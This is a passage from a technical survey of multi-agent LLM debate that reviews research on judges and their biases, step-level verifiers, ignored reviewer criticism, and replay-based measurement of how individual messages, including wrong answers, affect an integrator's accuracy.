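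The steps a judge must take before it decides may matter too. The critic in *RTLC* (2026) lists the strengths and weaknesses of every candidate before it writes an answer. It disagreed with the majority on 24 items and was right on 18 of them. That is a better record than GPT-4o's in the debates above, although the sample is small.

### Comparing the reasoning where it diverges

A judge that reads three full transcripts has to find the important disagreement by itself. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a system called AgentAuditor that finds it first:

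1. A program splits each agent's reasoning into short steps.
2. It merges steps with nearly the same meaning, starting from the beginning. Where the agents' steps differ, the path forks, so the messages form a tree.
3. At each fork, a language model called the auditor sees the shared steps, the next few steps on each branch, and the number of agents behind each one. It picks a branch by checking facts, logic, the conditions in the question and any added assumptions. It also prefers concise reasoning.
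4. The system follows that branch to the next fork and continues until it reaches an answer. It can also keep several branches open and choose between their answers at the end.

In the tank example, the branches would split at Tuesday's loss. One subtracts another 20 litres, and the other subtracts 10% of the remaining 180 litres. The auditor only has to decide which fits the question.

The auditor can see how many agents support each branch, so it may side with the majority. Yang, Li and colleagues therefore trained it on pairs of branches, one leading to a right answer and one to a wrong answer, and balanced the pairs so that the number of supporters didn't indicate which branch led to the right answer.

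AgentAuditor beat majority voting by an average of about 3.2 points across four multi-agent systems on four mathematics and knowledge benchmarks. On school maths, it kept the majority's answer in 97.3% of cases where the majority was right and chose the minority's answer in 65.4% of cases where the minority was right. Most of these tests used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. With Qwen2.5-7B, whose majority-vote accuracy already exceeded 92% on school maths, the gain was only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

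A further test on factual questions separates the effect of the tree from the effect of training. All four rules chose among the same three messages, and the figures are accuracy in per cent:

| Rule | MuSiQue (questions that combine several facts) | TriviaQA (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 29.8 | 59.9 |
| Judge reading whole messages | 30.5 | 58.5 |
| AgentAuditor without training | 32.3 | 60.9 |
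| AgentAuditor with training | 34.2 | 63.4 |

The tree helped on its own, and training added about two more points. On TriviaQA, the ordinary judge again recovered more of the correct answers that the vote had lost (53.0%, against 47.7% for the trained auditor), but it still lowered accuracy because it overturned too many correct majority answers.

When the trained auditor changed the majority answer on a disputed TriviaQA question, the new answer was right 38.8% of the time. That is less than half the classifier's flip precision of 81.2%, but accuracy on these questions rose from 44.0% to 50.7% because about one in eight changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. About half replaced one wrong answer with another.

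AgentAuditor could not have corrected most of the majority vote's errors because it can only choose between existing branches. None of the three agents had the right answer in 83% of those errors on MuSiQue and 76% on TriviaQA.

### Judges with blind spots and favourites

Other studies confirm that judges have blind spots, though these may not explain GPT-4o's wrong flips. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* shows that a judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. It therefore overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It also underrates stronger models, because it can't credit them on questions it gets wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that judges assessed other models' answers more accurately on questions they could answer themselves. So a judge is least reliable on the questions where the debaters most need help,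 unless it can answer questions that they can't.

A different kind of judge doesn't necessarily solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two specialised "decision models" and found that both kinds made many of the same mistakes. This is only indirect evidence about the classifier of He and colleagues, which mostly uses the agents' behaviour as input, not the content of their answers.

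Judges also favour familiar text. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of open models, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. A Qwen judge may prefer Qwen's answers because they are better, so the study compared how different judges rated the same answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% on average from the other three. All four families had an advantage with their own judge, from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and it remained after accounting for human ratings.

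The likely cause is that a judge assigns higher probability to its own family's writing. Controlling for this probability reduced the measured family effect by 61%. This would also explain why hiding the authors' names does so little. In a test with medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that removing the names reduced this bias by only about 8%.

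Some of a judge's apparent favouritism towards its own answers is ordinary error. A judge that approves its own wrong answer to a hard question might approve any model's wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a similar wrong answer from another model.

The order of the answers can affect a judge's choice more than who wrote them. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs. A designer should run every comparison in both orders and keep the majority's answer if the result changes. If the debaters come from different model families, it also makes sense to use a judge from a family that isn't in the debate.

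### Scoring each step

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores the solution as a whole. Step scores are appealing for filtering messages because they can show that most of a message is sound even if its answer is wrong. In the version of the tank example where C ends with 180 − 18 = 172, a good scorer would accept every step except the last.

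The scores can also weight a vote. In the method that *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes, the system adds up the scores of all solutions that give the same answer:

V(a) = Σ v(s), summed over the solutions s with answer a

If the verifier scores agents A and B at 0.2 and 0.3 for answering 160 litres, and agent C at 0.9 for answering 162, then 162 wins by a total score of 0.9 to 0.5. One agent can outvote two because the verifier may give very low scores, which agents typically don't give their own answers.

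On difficult material, however, process reward models often miss errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests verifiers on solutions to advanced competition problems. People have marked each step of these solutions as right or wrong. The main measure is balanced F1, which is high only if a verifier catches the wrong steps and accepts the right ones. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest process reward models score between 35 and 60 out of 100. As judges using the paper's own prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. Opus was usually right when it reported an error, but it missed more than a third of the errors.

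Trained verifiers also tend to do worse outside the subject they were trained on. *LLMs as a Jury* compared four of them, including two process reward models, with a vote among different models. The vote matched the best verifier on competition mathematics and beat all four on graduate-level science.

*LLMs as a Jury* also had one model score its own 12 solutions to each problem. Using those scores was no better than a plain vote on most benchmarks and seven points worse on the science questions. DeepSeek did much better at ranking its own solutions in the experiment by Ji and colleagues, possibly because it was given them side by side, while the model in *LLMs as a Jury* scored each one separately.

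### When correct criticism changes nothing

Finding an error doesn't help if the system keeps the wrong answer. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two systems made of copies of gpt-oss-120b, using the same 4,181 olympiad-style problems as the confidence audit. In the pipeline, a planner broke the problem down, a solver wrote an answer and a reviewer sent criticism back to the solver. In the group discussion, three agents worked on a shared answer and all had to approve it. Both systems could try again after submitting a wrong answer.

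| | Pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error (%) | 86.1 | 64.4 |
| Useful criticism that changed the next answer (%) | 33.6 | 93.5 |
| Useful criticism that led to a right answer (%) | 5.1 | 28.6 |
| Right answers kept despite a false warning (%) | 92 | 71 |
| Problems solved on the first submission (%) | 72.8 | 78.6 |
| Problems solved in the end (%) | 85.2 | 89.2 |

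The pipeline's reviewer was more precise, but the solver usually ignored it. In one case the reviewer supplied a corrected answer and the pipeline still submitted the old one. Ignoring the reviewer also meant that the solver kept correct answers that the reviewer had wrongly flagged.

Ignored criticism explains only part of the difference. Of the answers that changed after useful criticism, roughly 15% became right in the pipeline and 31% in the group. The two systems also differ in who sees what and who has to approve, so the comparison can't isolate a single cause.

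When the solver had to acknowledge each criticism, it usually did so but kept its answer. Useful criticism changed the answer only 17.5% of the time, less often than in the original pipeline. Placing the criticism directly in the solver's working text raised the share of problems solved to 86.3%, slightly above the original. But useful criticism still changed the answer less often than in the original, at 22.7%, so the improvement can't be explained by the solver acting on useful criticism more often.

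With Gemma 3 27B on a sample of 835 problems, useful criticism changed 9.2% of answers in the pipeline and 74.2% in the group, but the pipeline solved more problems (65.6% against 58.7%). A designer should therefore record separately whether the criticism was right, whether the answer changed, and whether the new answer was right.

More detailed criticism also helps. Wang, Singh and colleagues had a model retry competition problems after a panel of judges had found faults in its solutions. The retries were right 71.2% of the time when the model was told only which steps were faulty, and 76.2% of the time when it was also told what was wrong and how serious each fault was.

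### Scores and real checks

The judges, classifiers and reward models above all produce fallible scores. A score of 0.9 for C's answer makes it more likely to be right, but the system still has to weigh that score against two votes for 160. A real check uses fixed rules to test the answer against the problem. For example, a program that computes 200 × 0.9 × 0.9 gets 162, so the system can reject 160 however many agents voted for it.

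A program that fails a correct test is certainly wrong, but one that passes every test may still fail on an input nobody tried. A proof checker such as Lean can guarantee that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means the same as the original question. Someone also has to check the tests or the formal statement, particularly if an agent wrote them.

Running code does not always show whether it is correct. In the method studied by *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026), a system runs many candidate programs on test inputs without known correct outputs and prefers programs whose outputs agree. This is still a vote, and programs with the same bug will produce matching outputs. The method also needs inputs on which right and wrong programs behave differently, so it uses a model trained to find them.

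Where a real check exists, the system should apply it to every proposed answer before counting votes, including answers that only one agent gave. The system can often check individual steps too. In C's message with the answer 172, a calculator would confirm that 10% of 180 is 18 and reject 180 − 18 = 172, so the next reader would know which line to correct.

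## Measuring what a message contributes by removing it

Checking the arithmetic in C's message can show that 180 − 18 is not 172, but not whether the message helps the next agent, which may correct the subtraction or copy the mistake. To find out, a researcher can run that agent many times with the message and many times without it.

In *Wrong but Useful*, Yang and colleagues did this with stored messages to measure trajectory value. For a message m,

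value(m) = P(correct with the full pool) − P(correct without m)

where "correct" refers to the integrator's final answer. If the integrator solves the tank problem in 60% of runs with all three messages and in 10% of runs without C's, C's message has a value of +0.5. A negative value means that the integrator does better without the message. The value depends on the integrator and on the other messages, so it isn't a fixed property of the text. With an integrator that always solves the tank problem, every message has a value of zero.

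### The procedure

1. Have a "recruiter" model read the problem and describe five solver roles with different approaches, such as checking units or estimating bounds. Every role should make an honest attempt.
2. Have five agents each write one message without seeing the others' work. The message starts with the proposed answer, followed by the approach, the key idea, the riskiest assumption, something to check and a confidence level. Store the five messages and don't change them again.
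3. Run the integrator twice with all five messages. Its prompt warns that proposed answers may be wrong and asks it to verify the reasoning and write its own answer.
4. Run the same integrator five more times, leaving out a different message each time.
5. Have an evaluator model compare the seven final answers with the reference answer, which none of the other models may see.
6. Steps 3 to 5 make up one block. Run five blocks.

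Each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer scores 0. A block's difference is the average score of its two full-pool runs minus the score of its run without the message. The message's value is the average of these differences over all blocks. For example, if one full-pool run is right and the block's other two runs are wrong, the difference is 0.5.

Yang and colleagues used this procedure on 1,000 maths and science problems with each of two models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B. The same model wrote the messages and acted as integrator. An integrator told to take a vote could produce quite different values.

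### A pool with five wrong answers

One of the problems is to find the largest possible reduction in thickness when two rolls, each 450 mm in diameter, cold-roll a slab 250 mm thick with an angle of bite of 10°. The reference answer is about 7.00 mm, and the evaluator accepts anything from 6.60 to 7.40. Gemma's five agents proposed 3.45, 17.45, 1.73, 11.03 and 39.67, so this is an all-wrong pool.

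The answer in message A is 1.73 mm, but the message also contains the formula R tan² α for the largest reduction, where R is the roll radius and α is the angle of bite. With R = 225 and α = 10°, the formula gives the reference answer, 225 × 0.0311 = 7.00.

Message B proposes 39.67 mm. Its author weighed this against another result, 3.42, and chose the wrong one of two wrong numbers. (3.42 matches 225 × (1 − cos 10°), which is the bite of one roll. Doubling it for two rolls gives 6.84, an acceptable answer.)

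The integrator's results were:

| Messages it read | Right in the original runs | Right in later, fresh runs |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 5 of 10 | 13 of 40 |
| All except A | 0 of 5 | 0 of 20 |
| All except B | 5 of 5 | 19 of 20 |

In the fresh runs, A's value is 13/40 − 0/20 = +0.325, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.50. B's value is 13/40 − 19/20 = −0.625, with an interval from −0.81 to −0.44. In the original runs, every right answer was 7.00 and every wrong one was 3.42 or 39.67. The integrator may therefore have used A's formula in the runs it got right and B's numbers in the runs it got wrong, but removing whole messages can't show which part of a message made the difference.

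None of the usual filters handles this pool well:

| Filter | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Each answer has one vote, so any tie-break returns a wrong answer |
| Consensus rule | The agents disagree, so the debate continues |
| Most confident agent, or a judge's choice among the answers | Wrong, whichever answer wins |
| Confidence cutoff | May remove A, B, both or neither |
| Removing every wrong answer | The integrator has nothing to read |

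Even scoring each answer by how close it is to 7.00 would rank A's answer third, behind 3.45 and 11.03. A process reward model might do better because it could give A's formula a high score, but Yang and colleagues did not test one.

The example shows that one wrong message can help while another in the same pool does harm, but it doesn't show how often either happens. Yang and colleagues searched their finished results for an all-wrong pool with one strongly helpful and one strongly harmful message, and only one pool met all their conditions. The example is also unusual for its benchmark, a set of materials science questions called MaScQA. AgentsSci's *Measuring Multi-Agent Scientific Reasoning*, a data page for this line of research, reports that Gemma answered 93.9% of 642 MaScQA questions correctly with five messages and 94.4% working alone.

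### Ruling out other explanations

The two full-pool runs in a block have identical inputs, and the integrator runs at temperature 0, which should make it choose the most likely token every time. Even so, one run was right and the other wrong in 2.1% of Gemma's blocks and 7.3% of gpt-oss's. A single comparison of runs with and without a message could therefore show a difference that the message didn't cause.

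Rounding is a likely cause, because a server handles many requests together and the order in which it adds numbers depends on what else is in the batch. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) examined single tokens at points where small models were nearly undecided. Two identical batches of requests gave different estimates of a token's effect in 9% to 23% of cases. The disagreements disappeared with software that makes the calculation independent of the batch. Designers who run their own models can use such software, but those who use a hosted model may have to repeat their measurements instead.

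With 5,000 messages per model, some will look helpful by luck. Yang and colleagues estimated how many by shuffling the results within each block and applying the same labelling rule to the shuffled results. Suppose exactly one of the seven runs in each block is wrong. If the messages make no difference, the wrong run is equally likely to be any of the seven, five of which would make a message look helpful. The chance that the same removal produces the only wrong answer in all five blocks is 5/7⁵, or about 1 in 3,400.

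They also ran a version that keeps the full-pool results in place and shuffles only the five removals. This is necessary because an integrator may simply do better with five messages than with four, which would make all five look helpful even though none contributes more than the others.

When a message has a large measured effect in five blocks, part of that effect is usually luck. Yang and colleagues therefore ran 20 new blocks for the most promising wrong messages, in random order, alongside messages that had shown no effect. The new effects averaged only 35% of the originals. Even 20 blocks can miss a useful message. A message with a true value of 0.5 would pass the test 87% of the time, but one with a value of 0.3 would pass only 22%.

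A message could also help just by making the prompt longer. To check this, Yang and colleagues replaced messages with neutral text of the same number of words in the same position. If F, N and R are the integrator's accuracy with the full pool, with the neutral text and with the message removed, then

F − R = (F − N) + (N − R)

For example, if F is 60%, N is 45% and R is 40%, the message adds 20 points, 15 from its content and 5 from having some text in that position. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) lists length-matched text among the controls for claims that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour.

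Finally, a message graded wrong that helps may actually be right. Two of the researchers read 13 selected problems without seeing the automatic grades or the replay results. They agreed on 42 of 49 judgments, but on only 8 of 12 about whether the reference answer was right. The researchers also checked automatically for messages that propose a wrong answer but reach the right one somewhere in their reasoning. Thirteen selected problems can't validate the grades on the rest, so a designer who repeats the experiment should also check a random sample.

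### What the measurement costs

One block takes seven calls to the integrator and seven to the evaluator. Yang and colleagues used four blocks to choose a message to remove and a fifth to test that choice. Choosing the message took 56 calls per problem, on top of the calls that produced the messages. With K messages, B blocks take 2B(K + 2) calls, so four blocks with ten messages would take 96.

When the answers are whole numbers or option letters, a program can grade them instead of the evaluator model, which halves the number of model calls. On such questions, the program's grading matched the evaluator model's on at least 99.96% of Gemma's labels.

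Four blocks give only a rough estimate of any one message's value. If the integrator is right about half the time with or without the message, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.3, assuming the runs are independent. A value of +0.3 is therefore weak evidence that the message helps.

The need for reference answers is a bigger obstacle than the compute required. Nobody can grade the runs on a new question without a reference answer, and a system that already had the right answer could simply return it. Removal is therefore suited to a test set, where it can show whether a filter that needs little compute drops helpful messages. The results can also be used to train a predictor of which messages help, for instance one that uses the integrator's internal activations.

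### When messages overlap

Removing one message at a time can give misleading values when two messages contain the same information, or when each is useless without the other. In this invented example, the integrator is right 20% of the time with neither message and 80% of the time with both:

| | Right with either one alone | Value of each by removal | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both contain the missing step | 80% | 0 | +0.3 |
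| Each contains half of the solution | 20% | +0.6 | +0.3 |

If two messages both contain the missing step, each has a removal value of zero because the other still supplies the step. A designer who dropped every message with a value of zero would lose it. If each message instead contains half of the solution, removing either one loses the whole 0.6 gain in accuracy, so their values add up to 1.2.

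A comparison of four pools measures the interaction between messages i and j:

interaction = P(full pool) − P(without i) − P(without j) + P(without both)

Here the interaction is −0.6 for the shared step and +0.6 for the two halves. In tests on pools of three and four messages, Yang and colleagues found interactions beyond random variation for Gemma, with a typical size of about 0.15. They found no clear sign of interactions for gpt-oss.

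It is therefore safer to remove one message and measure the rest again before removing another. The reported results for the rolling problem don't include runs with both A and B removed, so they can't show whether the integrator still needs A's formula once B's numbers are gone.

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, accounts for overlap between messages by averaging what a message adds over every order in which the messages could join the pool. In the table, the first of two messages with the same step adds 0.6 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.3. The disadvantage is that five messages have 32 subsets to test, while removing them one at a time requires only six.

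Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, tested whether Shapley rankings are worth the extra computation. They removed agents from teams of GPT-5.4 agents on four benchmarks and ran the remaining agents again. They also tried other changes, such as giving an agent a different model. Rankings from changing one agent at a time had average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 with Shapley rankings, depending on the kind of change, and used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. But on a benchmark of office tasks, where two agents had the same role, the correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.50. Removing one agent at a time is a reasonable first choice, but a designer should also try removing near-duplicates together. Near-duplicates are probably common in debates, which often use copies of one model.

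In a debate with several rounds, B may also copy C's step into its second message. Deleting C's first message from the stored transcript then changes little, because the step is still there. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues more generally that removing parts of a system does not fully define what they contributed. Yang and colleagues avoided the copying problem because their agents never read each other's messages.

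### Replacing a message instead of removing it

For longer exchanges, a program can go back to the moment before a message, put a different one in its place and let the other agents continue from there. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, call their version of this C3. It works as follows:

1. Stop the run just before the agent writes its message.
2. Have the agent write several alternative messages from the same context.
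3. Let the rest of the team finish the task several times after each one.
4. Subtract the average result of the other alternatives from the average result of each message.

Suppose agent C writes four alternative messages, and the team is run four times with each, succeeding in 4, 3, 1 and 0 runs respectively. The first message's score is its success rate minus the average success rate of the other three: 1 − (0.75 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = +0.67.

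Removal compares a message with no message, while C3 compares it with what the same agent might otherwise have written. If agent C always explains that Tuesday's loss applies to 180 litres, C3 gives each of its messages about zero credit, even if the team would fail without them. Removal therefore suits a filter, which has to pass a message on or drop it, and C3 suits training, which aims to make an agent write its better messages more often.

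With two small Qwen agents on maths problems, C3 ranked alternative messages well after four runs of each. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with those from 16 separate runs, close to the 0.73 between rankings from two separate sets of 16 runs. A model trained to predict the results reached only 0.29.

The method becomes less reliable in longer chains of agents. Chen, Sun and colleagues split the runs for a team's first message into two halves and compared how the alternative messages ranked in each. The correlation fell from 0.64 with two agents to 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten, mainly because the alternatives differed less in their effect on the result. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that C3 needs more computation as the exchange gets longer and the number of messages grows.

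C3 is unbiased only if the program can restore everything that affects the rest of the run. For agents that only exchange text, restoring the transcript is nearly enough. Matteson found that feeding a transcript back to a model introduces small numerical differences. These seem to cancel out in averages, but they can change which tokens pass a cutoff, and could similarly change which messages a designer picks as "best".

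Agents with tools or memory need more care. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated tool-using task and restored each one several times. The restored runs always agreed with each other, but when tools failed at random 20% of the time, they differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 cases. The saved states omitted the random number generator's position, and restoring it removed every difference. A designer should therefore compare an unedited replay with the original run before changing any messages.

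*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a similar method to find the step that caused a failure. It resamples one step, reruns the rest, and uses Shapley values for steps that interact. So far its validation covers only synthetic cases.

### Asking a model what would have happened

An agent's contribution can also be estimated without rerunning the debate. *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) adds one round at the end, in which the other agents answer again while "disregarding the response from" that agent. For one agent in a debate of five agents and three rounds, this takes 4 model calls, compared with 12 for a new debate without that agent.

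The results, from GPT-3.5 and a weaker model, were mixed. In one test with three agents on school maths, rerunning the debate without a strong agent lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 75.7%, but asking the others to ignore that agent raised it to 81.1%. On exam questions, both methods lowered accuracy by similar amounts. An instruction to disregard a message can't undo its influence on answers the agents have already written.

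Newer models still often misjudge how a team would do without some of its agents. Lu and colleagues asked LLM judges to predict whether such reduced teams would succeed, then ran the teams. On a planning benchmark based on Minecraft, the judges were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because they predicted success for teams that failed. GPT-5.4 was no better at this than GPT-5-mini. Despite these errors, the judges sometimes ranked reduced teams well. When agents worked independently, the judges' rankings had a correlation of about 0.9 with the real ones on office tasks, but about −0.7 on a web research benchmark.

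Models do better at suggesting a repair for a run that they know has failed. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) showed 62 failed runs to 13 recent models and asked each model to replace one action. They restored the run to that point and let the original agent continue. As a control, they also replayed the original action, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt. The best model's replacements raised the success rate by 51.3 points over this control, although there were five failures that no model could repair. A designer can use such suggestions to decide which messages to test first, but should confirm any supposed effect by rerunning the system.

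## What removal tests found about wrong answers

Yang and colleagues ran the removal procedure on 1,000 problems, 200 from each of five benchmarks: Omni-MATH-2 (olympiad maths), JEEBench (engineering entrance exams), SciBench (university science), LAB-Bench (biology) and MaScQA (materials science). Most messages with wrong answers made no measurable difference to the integrator. With Gemma, some repeatedly helped the integrator and others repeatedly harmed it, and the correctness of the proposed answer could not be used to distinguish the helpful messages from the harmful ones. The results for gpt-oss were much weaker.

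### Testing the helpful messages again

In the original runs, 73 of Gemma's wrong-answer messages counted as helpful, meaning the 95% interval around each message's measured value was entirely above zero. Shuffled results produced about 25 such messages, so there were about 48 more than expected by chance. About 71% of this surplus came from a benefit shared by the whole pool, leaving a surplus of only about 14 messages that stood out from the rest of their pool. Without Omni-MATH-2, that remaining surplus was about 4, with an interval that included zero.

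The 20 fresh blocks provide better evidence. Of the 73 messages, 34 passed after a correction for testing many messages at once, compared with 2 of the 39 Gemma messages that had shown no effect and served as controls. After pooling these with the gpt-oss controls and allowing for the small numbers, the researchers expected at most 11.4 to 20.8 false passes, depending on how they scored the gpt-oss controls. So 34 is more than chance would explain, although the test doesn't identify which of the 34 are genuine.

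Only 8 of 42 messages passed on Omni-MATH-2, compared with 26 of 31 on the other benchmarks. The service that ran the model for Omni-MATH-2 had changed between the two sets of runs, so either the problems or the service could explain the lower pass rate. The evidence for useful errors is good for the five benchmarks together, but it may depend heavily on SciBench. Without SciBench, only 19 messages pass, fewer than the 22.7 false passes that the most cautious bound allows.

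A comparison of messages within the same pool supports the finding. On 17 problems, the researchers could compare a helpful message with others that had shown no effect. In the fresh runs, the helpful message's effect was 40 percentage points larger on average.

Grading errors may explain some of the cases. Two of the researchers checked 25 of the 73 answers, agreed that 22 were wrong and disagreed about three. The other 48 answers had only automated grading. If all 48 were right, which is unlikely, the surplus would almost disappear. An automatic check also found that six of the 73 messages contained the reference answer somewhere in their reasoning, but leaving these out changed little.

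A further set of runs tested a larger group of 165 wrong messages that had seemed helpful. The integrator was right 25.5 points more often with the message than without it, and 20.0 points more often with the message than with neutral text of the same length. About four fifths of the benefit therefore came from the messages' content rather than their length.

### Messages that did harm

Harmful effects were about as repeatable as helpful ones. Messages that seemed helpful in two blocks raised accuracy by 37.4 points in the other three, and messages that seemed harmful lowered it by 35.5. In the fresh runs, five of eight harmful messages did harm again. Replacing harmful messages with neutral text raised accuracy by 8.3 points, although the interval just includes zero.

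Helpful and harmful wrong messages were both rare. The neutral-text test covered 165 wrong messages that had seemed helpful, 151 that had seemed harmful and 2,135 that had shown no effect. The average effect on accuracy across all of Gemma's wrong messages was +0.43 points, because help and harm nearly cancelled out. The experiment therefore doesn't support passing on every wrong message.

### Right answers compared with measured effects

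Yang and colleagues next tested how much a filter loses if it knows only which proposed answers are right. They compared two rules, each of which could keep all five messages or remove one:

- The replay rule knows how accurate the integrator was without each particular message, and picks the best option.
- The correctness rule knows which answers are right. It also knows how accurate the integrator was, on average, after losing a right message or a wrong one. If removing a wrong message looks best, it removes one of the wrong messages at random.

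Both rules learned from four blocks of runs, and the fifth block tested their choices. Here is how they would work on two versions of the tank debate, with invented figures for the integrator's accuracy:

| Messages the integrator reads | Answers 160, 160 and 162 | Answers 160, 160 and 172 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 90% | 60% |
| Without A's | 92% | 75% |
| Without B's | 92% | 65% |
| Without C's | 20% | 10% |

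In the middle column, C has the right answer. The correctness rule reaches 92% by removing A's or B's message, and the replay rule also reaches 92%. In the last column, all three answers are wrong. Removing one of the messages gives an average accuracy of 50%, so the correctness rule keeps them all and stays at 60%. The replay rule removes A's message and reaches 75%. The correctness rule can't single out A's message because it has the same label as C's.

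Gemma's results followed this pattern. The replay rule was 1.61 percentage points more accurate (interval 1.01 to 2.25), or about 16 more correct answers per 1,000 problems. About 89% of that lead came from the 367 all-wrong pools, where the rule was roughly four points more accurate.

In 256 of the 262 pools with both right and wrong answers, the two rules were equally accurate. The integrator can probably find the right answer in many of these pools whichever message is missing, so neither rule can improve accuracy there. Where removal did make a difference, correctness predicted a message's value well, accounting for about 75% of the reliable variation in value within these pools. These results give no reason to prefer a wrong answer to a right one, and if a program or a person has verified one of the answers, the system should simply return it.

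In most all-wrong pools, too, the rules' choices made no measured difference to whether the integrator was right. In 111 of the 367, it was wrong in every recorded removal run, and in 167 it was right in every one. All the measured variation came from the remaining 89 pools. The researchers found where the gain was only after looking at the data, and they tested the rules on new runs of the same problems, so the size of the gain on new problems is unknown.

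They also tried giving the correctness rule more information, including how many agents shared an answer, how confident each agent was and how close each wrong answer was to the right one. This cut the replay rule's lead to 0.84 points. But splitting the messages into equally small random groups cut it by the same amount, so the gain seems to have come from having more groups to choose from. Wrong answers that were nearly right were not noticeably more useful than other wrong answers.

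### Simpler rules for removing a message

The replay rule needs reference answers and many extra runs, so the researchers also tested signals that a working system could use. Each rule had to remove exactly one of five messages, and the comparison was with removing one at random. The figures cover 2,000 pools, half from each model:

| Rule | Gain in accuracy over random removal (points) | 95% interval |
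|---|---|---|
| Replay | +2.56 | 2.09 to 3.06 |
| True correctness of each answer | +0.93 | 0.69 to 1.17 |
| Ranking model trained on 25 features of the messages | +0.15 | −0.31 to 0.61 |
| Message length | +0.11 | −0.38 to 0.61 |
| Stated confidence | +0.06 | −0.17 to 0.29 |
| LLM judge | +0.04 | −0.44 to 0.52 |
| Answer consensus | −0.03 | −0.38 to 0.30 |

The last five rules were indistinguishable from chance, and the narrow intervals make it unlikely that the test missed a large benefit. The test could also detect a useful signal, since the method recovered about 96% of the largest possible gain when the researchers planted an artificial signal in the data.

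Selecting messages by true correctness gained only about a third as much as replay. When all five answers are right or all five are wrong, the selection is random, so the whole gain comes from mixed pools, which made up about a quarter of Gemma's pools. If the share was similar for gpt-oss, knowing the right answers added about 3.5 points in mixed pools.

The table gives designers reason not to use agreement or confidence to choose which single message to withhold from an integrator. In the tank pool, where every answer was wrong, removing the least popular answer would remove C's message, the most useful of the three. The null result for confidence also fits the audit of confidence-based speaker selection.

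The table is much weaker evidence about these signals in their usual roles. A majority vote returns an answer with no integrator to correct it, so its accuracy is a separate question. A confidence cutoff can remove four messages or none, but here every rule had to remove one, even when keeping all five was best. The integrator still had the other four messages and was instructed to check them. In some gpt-oss tests that kept only one message, consensus and confidence were exceptions to the null result. Yang and colleagues did not test process reward models or judges trained for the task.

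### Predicting which errors will help

No selector that Yang and colleagues tried could identify useful errors in advance. They trained one on 100 problems and tested it on 100 new maths and logic questions, where it did 0.52 points worse than random removal (interval −1.80 to 0.54). Eleven selectors that needed little compute also failed to beat a random choice in Gemma's all-wrong pools.

Lu and colleagues' LLM judges and the trained model in Chen and colleagues' C3 experiments were also poor substitutes for rerunning the system.

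A selector that uses the reader's internal activations has done better. In *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded how each combination of messages changed the activations of the model reading them, and trained a scoring function to choose a combination. On two-choice questions that require several facts from Wikipedia, this was 4.4 to 7.2 points more accurate than passing on both available messages. The selector needed 340 training questions with known answers. The reader also has to process every combination before the selector can choose, and the number of combinations, including no messages, grows from four with two messages to 32 with five.

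This is evidence that message selection can work, at least with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The accuracy comparison did not separate wrong messages from right ones, so it can't show whether the selector finds useful errors.

### Weak results for gpt-oss

The same experiments gave little sign of useful errors with gpt-oss:

| | Gemma | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful wrong messages beyond the number expected by luck | 48.3 | 3.6 |
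| Later effect of wrong messages that first seemed helpful (points) | +37.4 | 0.0 |
| Later effect of wrong messages that first seemed harmful (points) | −35.5 | −7.9 |
| Messages that passed the fresh test | 34 of 73 | 3 of 23 |
| Upper bound on expected false passes | 11.4 to 20.8 | 2.9 |
| Lead of the replay rule over the correctness rule (points) | 1.61 | 0.74 |
| Average effect of a wrong message (points) | +0.43 | −1.66 |

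Even the three passes are doubtful. The test as first planned could not assess gpt-oss, and the figure comes from an amended version. Two of the three effects arose mainly because the token limit cut off some of the integrator's answers, so removing a message could change whether the integrator finished. Answers were cut off in 15.5% of gpt-oss's runs and 0.67% of Gemma's. The replay rule's lead is also fragile, since leaving out a single problem makes its interval include zero.

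Harm was easier to detect than help with this model. A designer using gpt-oss, or any model that nobody has tested this way, has no good reason to assume its wrong messages are useful.

### Answers written before the reasoning

Yang and colleagues asked for each message to begin with its answer, which probably increased the number of useful errors. An agent could commit to a guess and then write down a sound method, as in the rolling example.

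To measure this, the researchers had Gemma write new messages in both orders, using problems it could solve alone. The table shows the share of messages with wrong answers:

| Benchmark | Answer first | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| SciBench | 61.8% | 27.5% |
| JEEBench | 58.9% | 41.0% |
| MaScQA | 32.3% | 15.0% |
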